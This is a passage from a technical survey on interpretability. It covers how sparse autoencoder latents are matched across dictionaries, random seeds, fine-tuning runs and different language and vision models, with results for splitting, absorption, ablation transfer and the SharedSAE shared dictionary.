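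However, these directions belong to words rather than latents. A word's direction in one model can be matched to the same word's direction in the other, whereas researchers have to find a latent's counterpart. Word directions are also defined by their effect on the output, which may make them easier to align than features with less direct effects.

Any rotation may also fit strong features better than weak ones. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned language models trained separately on different languages. At layer 8, the rotation's error was 79 to 93 per cent as large as the target activations. Most of this error was in directions where the target activations vary little, and it hardly affected how well the mapped representations could be matched to their counterparts. But a rare or weak feature could lie in those directions.

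### Splitting and absorption

Even within one model, where no map is needed, two dictionaries can divide the same features among their latents differently. In splitting, several latents together cover the tokens that a single, more general latent would cover. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has one latent that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on tokens starting with a capital "L". A different dictionary might have a single latent for both.

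Absorption means that a general latent stays inactive on some inputs that have its feature, because a more specific latent supplies the feature there. In another Gemma dictionary, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with "s", but not on "short", where latent 1085, a latent for that word, fires instead. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction.

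Chanin and colleagues checked this with ablation. On the word "short", removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other latent. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085, removing the rest of it had no significant effect.

Absorption happens because it makes a dictionary sparser. Suppose a general feature and a specific one have directions at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents need firing values of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing midway between them can produce the same activation with a firing value of √2 ≈ 1.41. If the specific feature never occurs without the general one, the dictionary can use the combined latent whenever the specific feature occurs. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues recovered all four perfectly when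 they occurred independently, but found absorption when one occurred only together with another.

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. It notes that these rates are measured against directions found by probes, which may not be the model's own units.

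Methods that give every latent exactly one partner can't handle either problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. This works perfectly if one dictionary is a reordered copy of the other. But suppose a latent splits into two that have the same direction, never fire together, and each account for half of the original's squared firing. Each half has a firing similarity of √½ ≈ 0.71 with the original, but only one can be its partner. The other has to pair with an unrelated latent or go unpaired.

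Absorption can be harder to notice. If the specific latent absorbs 36 per cent of the general latent's squared firing, what remains of the general latent has a firing similarity of √0.64 = 0.8 with the original. In the idealised case that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, the specific latent and the combined latent that replaces it fire in exact proportion, so their similarity is 1. The average of the two similarities is 0.9, which looks like good agreement. But removing the combined latent also removes the general feature, while removing the original specific latent does not. The underlying activations are identical in both examples, so a poor match between latents is not by itself evidence that two models have different features.

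### Dividing the total among latents

Suvorikova and colleagues allow a latent to have several partners. They give each latent a weight equal to its energy, the average of its squared firing value, and scale the weights in each dictionary to add up to 1. A transport plan then distributes the energy of every latent in the first dictionary among the latents of the second. P_jk is the amount that goes from j to k. All of latent j's energy, a_j, has to go somewhere, and latent k has to receive exactly its own energy, b_k. Moving energy between latents that fire differently costs more:

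c_jk = 2 × (1 − s_fire(j, k)).

The plan minimises the total cost plus a penalty, with weight ε, that favours spreading the energy more widely. The difference between the dictionaries is then

D = Σ_j Σ_k P_jk·c_jk,

and latent j contributes Σ_k P_jk·c_jk. These contributions add up exactly to D, with no interaction terms.

In an invented example, dictionary A has two latents with half of the energy each. We compare it with three others that also have two equal latents, and in each case the best plan pairs latent 1 with latent 1 and latent 2 with latent 2:

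| Compared with | Firing similarity, latent 1 | Firing similarity, latent 2 | Contribution, latent 1 | Contribution, latent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The total disagreement is the same in all three comparisons, but it comes entirely from latent 2 with B, entirely from latent 1 with C, and equally from both with D. Someone could reuse latent 1 with B but not with C.

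A latent can also contribute little to the total and still be badly matched. No cost exceeds 2, so a latent with 0.1 per cent of the energy can add at most 0.002, even if the other dictionary has nothing like it. For a rare latent, the cost per unit of energy is more informative, but it isn't entirely independent of the other latents, because they are all matched to the same set of possible partners.

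The plan handles splitting and absorption better than one-to-one matching. It sends half of the split latent's energy to each of the two new latents. In the absorption example, it sends 64 per cent of the general latent's energy to its reduced version and 36 per cent to the combined latent, if ε is close to zero and no other latents interfere. The split still has a cost of 2 × (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.59 per unit of energy, although nothing is missing from the second dictionary. The costs also depend on how similarity is measured. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case of absorption in which measuring similarity by the latents' effects instead of their firing changes where the general latent's energy goes.

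### Results from four language models

Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They trained five autoencoders for each of seven combinations of model and dictionary size, 35 in all, and based the costs on firing similarity.

A pair of latents from TinyStories-1M shows why one number is not enough to describe a match. Both respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, almost 99 per cent of the first latent's energy goes to the second, but this makes up only 55 per cent of the energy the second receives. The second latent therefore covers nearly everything the first does, and much more.

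In the three larger models, much of the disagreement came from latents with little energy. The highest-energy latents, which together held about half of the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 per cent of the total disagreement, while the lowest-energy latents, with about a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent. The highest-energy group had at most 16 latents in any of these dictionaries, and they often fired on punctuation and common function words. A set score that gives more weight to high-energy latents can therefore look good mainly because of a handful of latents that few people want to transfer.

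The results also depend on the text. In TinyStories-1M, the average cost was 2.6 per cent higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. About two thirds of this difference arose because the energy was distributed differently among the latents, and the rest because the costs between latents changed. The difference did not hold up in the larger models once the researchers used ten seeds for each. In GPT-2 with 3,072 latents, the total difference was near zero because two changes nearly cancelled out. The costs between latents raised the total by 0.0027, and the shift in energy lowered it by 0.0029. In each of the seven combinations, the fraction of energy going to particular partners differed between the two topics in between 55 and 91 of 120 tests.

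The fractions for single pairs are less reliable for Pythia than for GPT-2 and TinyStories-33M. When a Pythia dictionary was compared with itself, so that every latent had an identical partner, the plan sent only 28 to 29 per cent of the energy to that partner, compared with 73 to 81 per cent for the other two models. The penalty for concentrated plans spreads the energy over other latents. A smaller ε would reduce this spreading but make the plan more sensitive to errors in the estimated costs. At the ε used for these comparisons, a low fraction for a pair of Pythia latents is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

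## How far single latents agree when only the random seed changes

When a latent in one model's dictionary has no counterpart in another's, the models may differ, or the dictionaries may have divided similar activations in different ways. Training a second dictionary on the first model helps distinguish these explanations. If it is trained on the same text and only the random seed changes, which sets the dictionary's initial weights, any disagreement comes from the dictionaries. A latent that doesn't reappear under these conditions can't yet be attributed to the model, so it can't yet be counted as a feature that two models share.

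Suppose 40 per cent of model A's latents have a match in model B's dictionary, but only 42 per cent have a match in a second dictionary trained on A with a different random seed. Almost all of the mismatch then arises without model B, so it is little evidence of a large difference between the models.

### How many latents recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. They paired the latents one to one by decoder direction, and again by encoder direction, which determines how strongly a latent responds to an activation. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared.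 In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were.

Adding more runs recovered some of the missing latents, but with nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fires with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine of 0.10, responds to fragments inside longer words. A latent that fails to recur may therefore represent something real that the other run missed.

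Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough dictionaries to give each latent its own recurrence rate. In their 96 runs on GPT-2, the average latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They compared only decoder directions and let several latents have the same match, which is a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose's. The average also combines two distinct groups, since about half of the latents recurred in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. The sizes of these groups depend on the rule that keeps the dictionary sparse:

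| Sparsity rule | Latents firing per token | Variance explained | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The dictionary with the most reproducible latents also reconstructs the activations worst. Reproducibility varies with depth too. In GPT-2, 22 per cent of TopK latents at layer 4 almost never recurred, compared with 3 per cent at layer 10. Unstable latents, meaning those that failed to recur, were more often about spelling. Among reasonably accurate descriptions, 39 per cent of those for unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

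Paulo and Belrose also found L1 dictionaries more reproducible than TopK ones, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the reverse on Pythia-160M. Their TopK dictionaries had an average matched cosine of about 0.80, and they argue from this that high consistency is attainable. They chose the settings that gave each design its highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what an arbitrary public dictionary would achieve. Differences in the number of latents that never fire may also explain part of the conflict.

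The cosine averaged 0.80 overall, but it depended strongly on how often a latent fired. Latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while those that fired more than 26,700 times per million averaged 0.96. This is a problem for anyone who wants to transfer a latent for a rare but dangerous topic.

Whether a latent recurs across seeds is imperfect evidence of whether it represents a real feature. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 known features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the dictionaries scored only 0.77 against each other. When a dictionary has more latents than there are features, several latents can represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs keep different ones. Also, a mistake that training rewards,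 such as absorption, could recur in every run.

Recurrence is still a useful check because a latent can have a readable description even when the model has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automated descriptions of the latents could score well.

### Stable spaces, unstable directions

Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents span reproducible spaces rests partly on effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions effectively spans. In equal-sized samples, the effective rank of the unstable directions was 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable set in one run also approximated the unstable sets in other runs well. This is a fairly loose form of agreement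 when the space is large, because a space with 60 per cent of the dimensions captures about 60 per cent of the squared length of even a random direction.

A synthetic experiment shows more clearly how dictionaries can recover the same space without recovering the same directions in it. The researchers built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in many different directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The runs also agreed on the plane much better than chance, but each run divided it differently. As a result, latents for the twenty features had a recurrence rate of only about 0.25, even though those features were real.

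A set of latents can therefore be stable even when the individual latents in it are not. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way. With longer training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

### Removing a latent and removing its match

Even if a latent's direction recurs, its effect may not, because the matching latent may fire on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested the effects directly in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each patch at every layer.

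Li trained five dictionaries, differing only in their seeds, for each of three settings. From each dictionary Li sampled 128 latents and matched each one by decoder direction to a latent in each of the other four, for 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed a latent from the activations, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the encoder's output, δ. Removing the match from the original activations gave a second change, δ′. The output error of the pair is

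ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 photographs that neither dictionary had seen in training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. If the match has exactly the right kind of effect but at half strength, ε is 0.25 and the pair just passes.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
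| Latents in each dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Latents that pass in all four other dictionaries, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines that high still failed. Comparing directions alone would have counted those 208 as recurring latents.

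The low pass rate at layer 6 may have more than one cause. Edits at layer 6 go through six later layers, compared with one in the other two settings. The layer 6 dictionaries were also much less sparse, with 552 latents firing on an average patch, against 76 for the smaller DINOv2 dictionaries at layer 11. The rate also depends on the chosen limit of 0.25, but a limit of 0.1 or 0.5 would change it only to 7.5 or 16.3 per cent.

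Even 12 per cent is far above chance. In one control, Li froze the second dictionary's directions at random values and trained only its encoder and constants. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In another, Li kept the trained dictionaries but gave each latent the match of a different latent, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed. The second control tests the matching better, because the random-direction dictionaries in the first also reconstructed the activations less well and had more latents firing.

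A third control used dictionaries trained on random noise with the same covariance as the real activations. Li tried this in two settings, and only one of 5,120 pairs passed in total. By contrast, McCann's dictionary for the bracket-checking model reconstructed such noise almost as well as real activations. Matching the effect of a single latent is evidently much harder than reconstructing the whole activation.

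The same latents tended to pass repeatedly. At layer 6, 50 of 640 latents passed in all four other dictionaries. If each pair had passed independently with a probability of 12 per cent, about one latent in 5,000 would have done so. The test therefore identifies particular latents whose effects another run is likely to reproduce.

### The error at the edited layer

Running the later layers for every pair takes a lot of computation. Li therefore also compared what the two latents contribute to the edited layer itself. If a latent adds z·d to an activation and its match adds z′·d′, with both directions of length 1, the squared difference over all patches is

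Σ‖z′·d′ − z·d‖² = Σz′² + Σz² − 2(d·d′)·Σz·z′.

Dividing by Σz² gives the layer error

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two sets of firing values, and r is the size of the match's firing values relative to the first latent's. In the terms of Suvorikova and colleagues, c is the direction similarity and ρ is the firing similarity.

A pair with c = 0.96, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1 has an error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.272, just over the limit of 0.25, although both similarities look high. Rescaling the match to the best value of r, cρ = 0.864, lowers the error only to 1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.254, which is still above the limit.

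| Direction cosine c | Firing cosine ρ | Relative size r | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.157 |
| 0.96 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the directions are identical, but the error is as large as if the match did nothing.

Li compared two ways of predicting which pairs would pass that take little compute. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. It was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, or at most 3.4 per cent. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. It was wrong for 23 to 34 pairs, or at most 1.3 per cent. These error rates are low, but they make the rules look more accurate than they are when few pairs pass. At layer 6, predicting that every pair fails would be wrong for only 12 per cent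 of pairs. The cosine rule was wrong for 2.2 per cent there, but it missed 53 of the 304 pairs that passed.

Li chose the limit of 0.25, the cosine rule and the controls with random directions and noise before measuring the three settings, and added the layer rule and the control with exchanged matches afterwards. On 500 new photographs, the layer rule still made fewer errors, with 27 to 42 per setting using a threshold fitted on separate pairs, compared with 56 to 81 for the cosine rule. It also kept its advantage on a second sample of latents.

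Li planned to check whether latents that pass keep the same meaning in the other dictionary, but couldn't, because fewer than a tenth of the latents could be named from the objects labelled in the photographs. A pass is therefore evidence about a latent's effect, and only indirect evidence about what it represents.

The layer rule can also accept a bad match. For one pair in DINOv2, the layer error was 0.178 but the output error was 0.451 on a third set of photographs, so the one remaining layer had greatly enlarged the difference. The rule is still useful for screening, since at layer 6 it took about a hundredth of a second per pair beyond computing the activations, while running the later layers added about one second. Li recommends the full test where the final effect of an edit matters.

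### Replacing one latent with several

Some latents could fail because the other dictionary splits them into several. Li tested this by choosing up to eight latents whose combined contribution came closest to the original's. This added no passes at layer 6, one for SigLIP and five for the smaller DINOv2 dictionaries. Fitting a weighted sum of every latent in the other dictionary did somewhat better, with 41, 47 and 62 additional passes respectively. But among the thousands of pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or less, this method produced only 17 passes in total.

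Splitting therefore explains few of the failures in these dictionaries. Two dictionaries could still span the same space even though their individual latents differ. The latents in one could then combine to give the direction of a latent in the other, but they may not fire at the right times to reproduce its contribution.

### Training for agreement

Low agreement comes partly from the training method, so better training might raise it. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the few firing values that best reconstruct each activation with the current dictionary, and then improves the dictionary. It also penalises latents that fire together and point in nearly the same direction.

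Across two vision models and two language models, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, and the average correlation between their firing values was 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent higher than the averages for six existing kinds of autoencoder, and 1.9 and 13.3 per cent higher than the best existing result on each measure. In a large dictionary for the image model CLIP, about 9,000 of 12,288 latents had an average cosine above 0.7 with their matches in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a standard autoencoder.

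If these gains hold in larger models, a latent with no counterpart in a second model would be better evidence that the models really differ. However, Choi and colleagues tested only small models, and they measured the latents' directions and firing but not their effects on the output. In their synthetic data, dictionaries that agreed more also recovered the true features better. They note that agreement alone does not establish such recovery, and it was misleading in one of their own experiments. Without the penalty on similar latents, the directions for Pythia agreed slightly better across runs (0.84 against 0.81), but the dictionary contained 3,191 duplicates.

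Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Archetypal autoencoders, which restrict every direction to a weighted average of representative data points, had appeared unusually stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the runs in the original comparison all started with identical directions. When they started the runs from different random directions on Pythia-160M, the average distance to the nearest direction in the other run was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary TopK dictionary. They propose tracking this distance throughout training to see whether runs that start apart converge.

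According to Paulo and Belrose, all the autoencoders in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so matches between them may partly reflect that shared start.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the directions from dictionaries trained in several independent runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with the directions that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable latents. Some latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that directions found in only some runs can still help with reconstruction.

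### Noise between fine-tuning runs

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version adds another source of randomness, because a second run of the same fine-tuning could produce a different model even if the dictionary were perfectly reproducible. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using dictionaries trained only on the base model.

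They recorded which latents at layer 14 fired together with which latents at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the share of their combined links that appear in only one of them. They compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers, DPO (which trains on preferences between answers), and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning).

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model | Runs farther from base than any two reruns are from each other |
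|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed the links, but reruns differed from each other by more than half as much as each differed from the base model. A researcher with a single finetuned model would attribute the whole difference from the base to the training method. The differences after GRPO were no larger than the noise, even though the models had improved at their task. Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, since the comparison can't rule out a small change common to every run.

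The number of reruns limits how strong the evidence can be. If fine-tuning makes no more difference than a rerun does, the base model is statistically just one more run. With k reruns, any of the k + 1 models could stand apart from the others by chance, so the probability that the base does can be as high as 1/(k + 1), however large the distance. That limit is 1/5 with four reruns, and reaching the usual 5 per cent level takes nineteen. Chen and colleagues later trained twenty supervised models, and all twenty were farther from the base than any two were from each other.

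Technical differences can be as large as the effect under study. Rebuilding the links on another type of graphics processor changed the result by about as much as two reruns differ. It also changed how many of four DPO runs fell outside the range at 12, 29 and 60 steps, from 0, 2 and 4 to 1, 3 and 3. The researchers therefore withdrew their earlier conclusion that the effect grew with training.

The distance covers thousands of links, so it is set-level evidence, but the same comparison would work for one latent. Suppose a latent fires 30 per cent less often after fine-tuning. The drop is weak evidence about the training method if the latent's firing rate varies by 25 per cent among reruns, and much stronger evidence if it varies by 2 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest scoring crosscoder latents against reruns in this way, but have not done so.

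## One dictionary for four language models: set results and single-latent results

The dictionary SharedSAE is a useful example because Ognev and colleagues tested its latents both as a set and one at a time. They trained it on four language models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model comes from a different developer and splits text into tokens differently.

### Four encoders and one list of latents

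One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers therefore extended a window of tokens in each model until all four windows contained the same text, and kept the activation at the last token of each window. In 93 per cent of cases, one token per model was enough. The alignment produced 4 million positions from English educational web pages. The activations come from a layer about 85 per cent of the way through each model.

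The dictionary has 32,768 latents, but the models share only the numbering. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so latent 4,217 has four decoder directions and four firing values. At each position 128 latents fire, and there are two ways of choosing them:

- **Joint selection.** Each encoder computes a firing value for every latent. The researchers scale each model's list of values to length 1, add up the four lists and keep the 128 latents with the highest totals. Without the scaling, Gemma's much larger activations gave it 93 per cent of the vote in one test.
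- **Solo selection.** One model's encoder picks its own top 128, with no information from the others. Anyone who uses the dictionary on a single model has to work this way.

Training minimises

average own-model error + average cross-model error + a small term for unused latents.

The own-model error measures how badly each decoder reconstructs its model's activation from that model's firing values. The cross-model error measures how badly it does this from another model's firing values, after one overall rescaling, for each of the twelve possible pairings. Training therefore directly rewards firing values that are interchangeable between models.

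### Results for the whole dictionary

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with four separate autoencoders of the same size, one per model. With solo selection, SharedSAE explained on average 80.3 per cent of the variance in the activations and the separate autoencoders explained 83.1 per cent, so SharedSAE explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as they did.

They also inserted the reconstructions into the running models and measured the cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction. As an invented example, suppose an untouched model has a loss of 2.4, which rises to 7.4 when the average activation replaces every activation and to 2.6 when the reconstruction does. The reconstruction then recovers (7.4 − 2.6)/(7.4 − 2.4) = 0.96 of the loss. The measured fraction averaged 0.957 for SharedSAE and 0.963 for the separate autoencoders.

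The difference is larger in KL divergence from the untouched model's output, which averaged 0.330 against 0.274. For Qwen it was 0.309 against 0.186, although the recovered cross-entropy fell only from 0.974 to 0.958. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the actual next token, so a reconstruction can shift probability among the other tokens without changing the cross-entropy.

A more demanding test passes one model's firing values through another model's decoder. This recovered 0.94 of the second model's cross-entropy on average, only about 0.015 less than using the second model's own firing values, but the KL divergence roughly doubled, from 0.27–0.32 to 0.45–0.65. This is good evidence that the four lists of firing values carry much of the same information. But the decoder receives all 128 active latents at once, so a few badly matched ones could go unnoticed.

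When each model selected its 128 latents independently, all four chose an average of 58.9 of the same latents per token. Shuffling latents among others of similar frequency reduced this to about 3. Ognev and colleagues then reconstructed each activation from only the latents that all four models had chosen at that position. These explained 72.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 74.6 per cent for an equal number of each model's strongest latents. The common choices therefore include much of what matters for reconstruction. However, they change from token to token, so the average does not correspond to a fixed list of 59 latents.

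### Agreement in firing

For single latents, the researchers correlated each latent's firing values between every two models over 300,000 positions not used for training, and took the median correlation over the six pairs of models. They then found the 50 positions where the latent fired most strongly in each model and counted how many were the same in two models.

As a control, they matched latents from the separate autoencoders. They paired each latent with the one in the other model whose firing correlated with it most strongly, and several latents could have the same partner. This control is generous because no one-to-one matching could achieve higher correlations.

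| With solo selection | SharedSAE | Matched separate autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Median firing correlation | 0.785 | 0.428 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 86% | 35% |
| Median overlap of the top 50 positions | 31.5 | 13.5 |

The overlap covers 21,123 latents for SharedSAE and 31,742 for the control, because a latent had to fire at least 50 times in both models to count. This unequal coverage could have favoured SharedSAE, so Ognev and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 13,065 most-used latents from each, and the overlap was 33 for SharedSAE and 13 for the control. When a position had to be in the top 50 of all four models, the median was 26, but this used a smaller sample and only the 6,869 latents that fired often in every model.

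Each latent has its own correlation, so anyone who wants to reuse latent 4,217 could look up its value. About 3 per cent of the latents had correlations near zero. They accounted for only 0.1 per cent of all selections, so the reconstruction scores would hardly change even if all of them were mismatched.

Agreement also persisted on text the dictionary had not been trained on. On Wikipedia articles, the median correlation was 0.72, and the four models had 21 of their top 50 positions in common.

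### Descriptions that fit four models

To test whether 90 latents had the same meaning in all four models, the researchers wrote a separate description of each latent from each model's strongest activations before comparing the four. The descriptions described the same concept for 88 latents and partly agreed for the other two.

These 90 came from a pool of 280 candidates. Ognev and colleagues had chosen 250 of them because they were widely used, responded to more than one token and had firing values that correlated well between models. The other 30 were detectors for single tokens. When a latent's firing correlates well between models, its strongest activations will often include the same passages in every model, and similar passages should lead to similar descriptions. So 88 out of 90 is strong evidence about those latents, but it is not an estimate for the other 32,000.

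A second test used 100 latents sampled by how often they fire, which makes it more representative. An automated method called FADE scored each description in each model for four properties:

- **Clarity** is whether the description is specific and unambiguous.
- **Responsiveness** is whether the latent's activations correspond to the described concept.
- **Purity** is whether the description picks out this latent and not unrelated activations.
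- **Faithfulness** is whether intervening on the latent changes the behaviour that the description names.

When each latent had one description for all four models, only about 17 per cent of latents reached a clarity of 0.9 in at least one model. Taking the clearest of four descriptions raised this to 30 per cent. The separate autoencoders also had few clear descriptions, so the low rate is probably due more to the labelling method than to sharing a dictionary. Descriptions that were clear in one model usually transferred well, with an average clarity of 0.850 across the models.

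The researchers then correlated the scores between models without requiring clear descriptions. The correlations were 0.929 for clarity, 0.919 for both responsiveness and purity, and 0.371 for faithfulness.

A high correlation here means that a description which works in one model tends to work in the others, but the descriptions can still be bad. If the same half of the latents scored 0.9 in every model and the other half scored 0.1, the correlation would be 1 even though half of the descriptions were useless. The correlation is much lower for faithfulness, the only one of the four scores that involves an intervention. Some of the gap could be noise, since faithfulness scores were low throughout. Scoring the same latents twice in one model would show how high the correlation could be.

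Ognev and colleagues also started from concepts and searched for matching latents, using 13 families of concepts that earlier interpretability work had reported. They wrote eight matched pairs of texts for each family and accepted a latent only if it distinguished the paired texts in all four models, ranking candidates by their result in the model where they did worst. The latent's strongest activations on other text also had to fit the concept. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a correlated topic rather than the concept itself. One that passed, latent 1537, responds to praise in both English and French. This procedure comes closest to a test for universal features, because a high average cannot make up for failure in one model.

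### Effects on the output

To compare what shared latents do in each model, the researchers computed two scores for labelled latents. The input score measures how well a latent reflects what is in the text, and the output score measures how much it influences what the model writes. Between models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. A latent's output score in one model therefore predicts only about a quarter of the variation in its output score in another.

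They tested the 280 candidates more directly by adding each latent's direction to a model's activations, at four times its typical strong firing value, and listing the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents.

The overlap is an underestimate because it counts only identical strings. For example, a latent for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma but the Chinese equivalents in Qwen. But a mismatched latent is an easy control to beat. Two different latents about geology might also promote some of the same words, and comparing those would show whether the test can distinguish the right latent from a similar one.

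Steering gave clearer effects on a smaller sample. Ognev and colleagues steered each model with 12 labelled latents, ten for high-level concepts and two for particular words, and had language models judge the texts with the condition hidden. At the value a latent naturally takes when it fires strongly, the concept appeared in an additional 16 to 22 per cent of texts, with little loss of coherence. At twice that value, the increase was 30 to 42 per cent, but the texts were noticeably less coherent. Random latents added at the same strength changed the rate by at most 4 percentage points.

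Some latents failed consistently, which the average doesn't show. Latents for geology and for text in capital letters worked in all four models at double strength, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names, large quantities and years in citations did not work at any strength. These latents may fire on the same tokens in every model and still be useless for steering, because a latent that detects a word doesn't necessarily make the model produce it.

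Ognev and colleagues call the functional alignment partial and write that their results "do not establish latent-level causal equivalence". None of these tests removes the same latent from two models and compares the effects on the same text, which would come closer to showing such equivalence.

### How joint selection inflates agreement

SharedSAE's nearest predecessor shows how much the selection rule matters. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents on the image model DINO and on the image and text halves of CLIP. SPARC always selects latents jointly and also has a cross-reconstruction loss. To measure agreement, they took the 50 test items that activated a latent most strongly in each model, counted their object labels, and calculated the overlap between the counts.

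| Selection | Cross-reconstruction loss | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | yes | 0.80 |
| Joint | no | 0.73 |
| Separate | yes | 0.26 |
| Separate | no | 0.17 |

Joint selection alone accounts for most of the improvement. Part of that effect follows from the procedure. If a latent is jointly selected on only 60 images, any two lists of its top 50 must share at least 40 images, whatever the models represent. But joint selection during training could also produce latents that really correspond better.

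Ognev and colleagues separated the two explanations by letting each model select alone, using versions of both dictionaries trained on the four language models:

| | SharedSAE, joint | SharedSAE, solo | SPARC, joint | SPARC, solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median firing correlation | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| Latents in that median | 25,374 | 27,439 | 7,194 | 31,812 |
| Median overlap of top 50 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 34 | 0 |

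With joint selection, SPARC looks slightly better, but its medians fall to zero with solo selection. SharedSAE's correlation also drops with solo selection, by about 0.12, so joint selection inflates its results too.

Even when latents were selected separately for each model, all four had 49 of 128 latents in common at an average position, so SPARC's zero correlations don't mean that the models share nothing. Gemma used only 7,719 latents, while OLMo used 31,097. Pairs that include Gemma are compared on a small group of frequent latents and have median correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs are compared on many thousands of rare latents and have medians of zero. The result therefore depends on both the selection rule and which latents are compared. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SPARC, because its per-latent results come from a version trained for 8 passes through the data,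 whereas SharedSAE was trained until it stopped improving, after 62.

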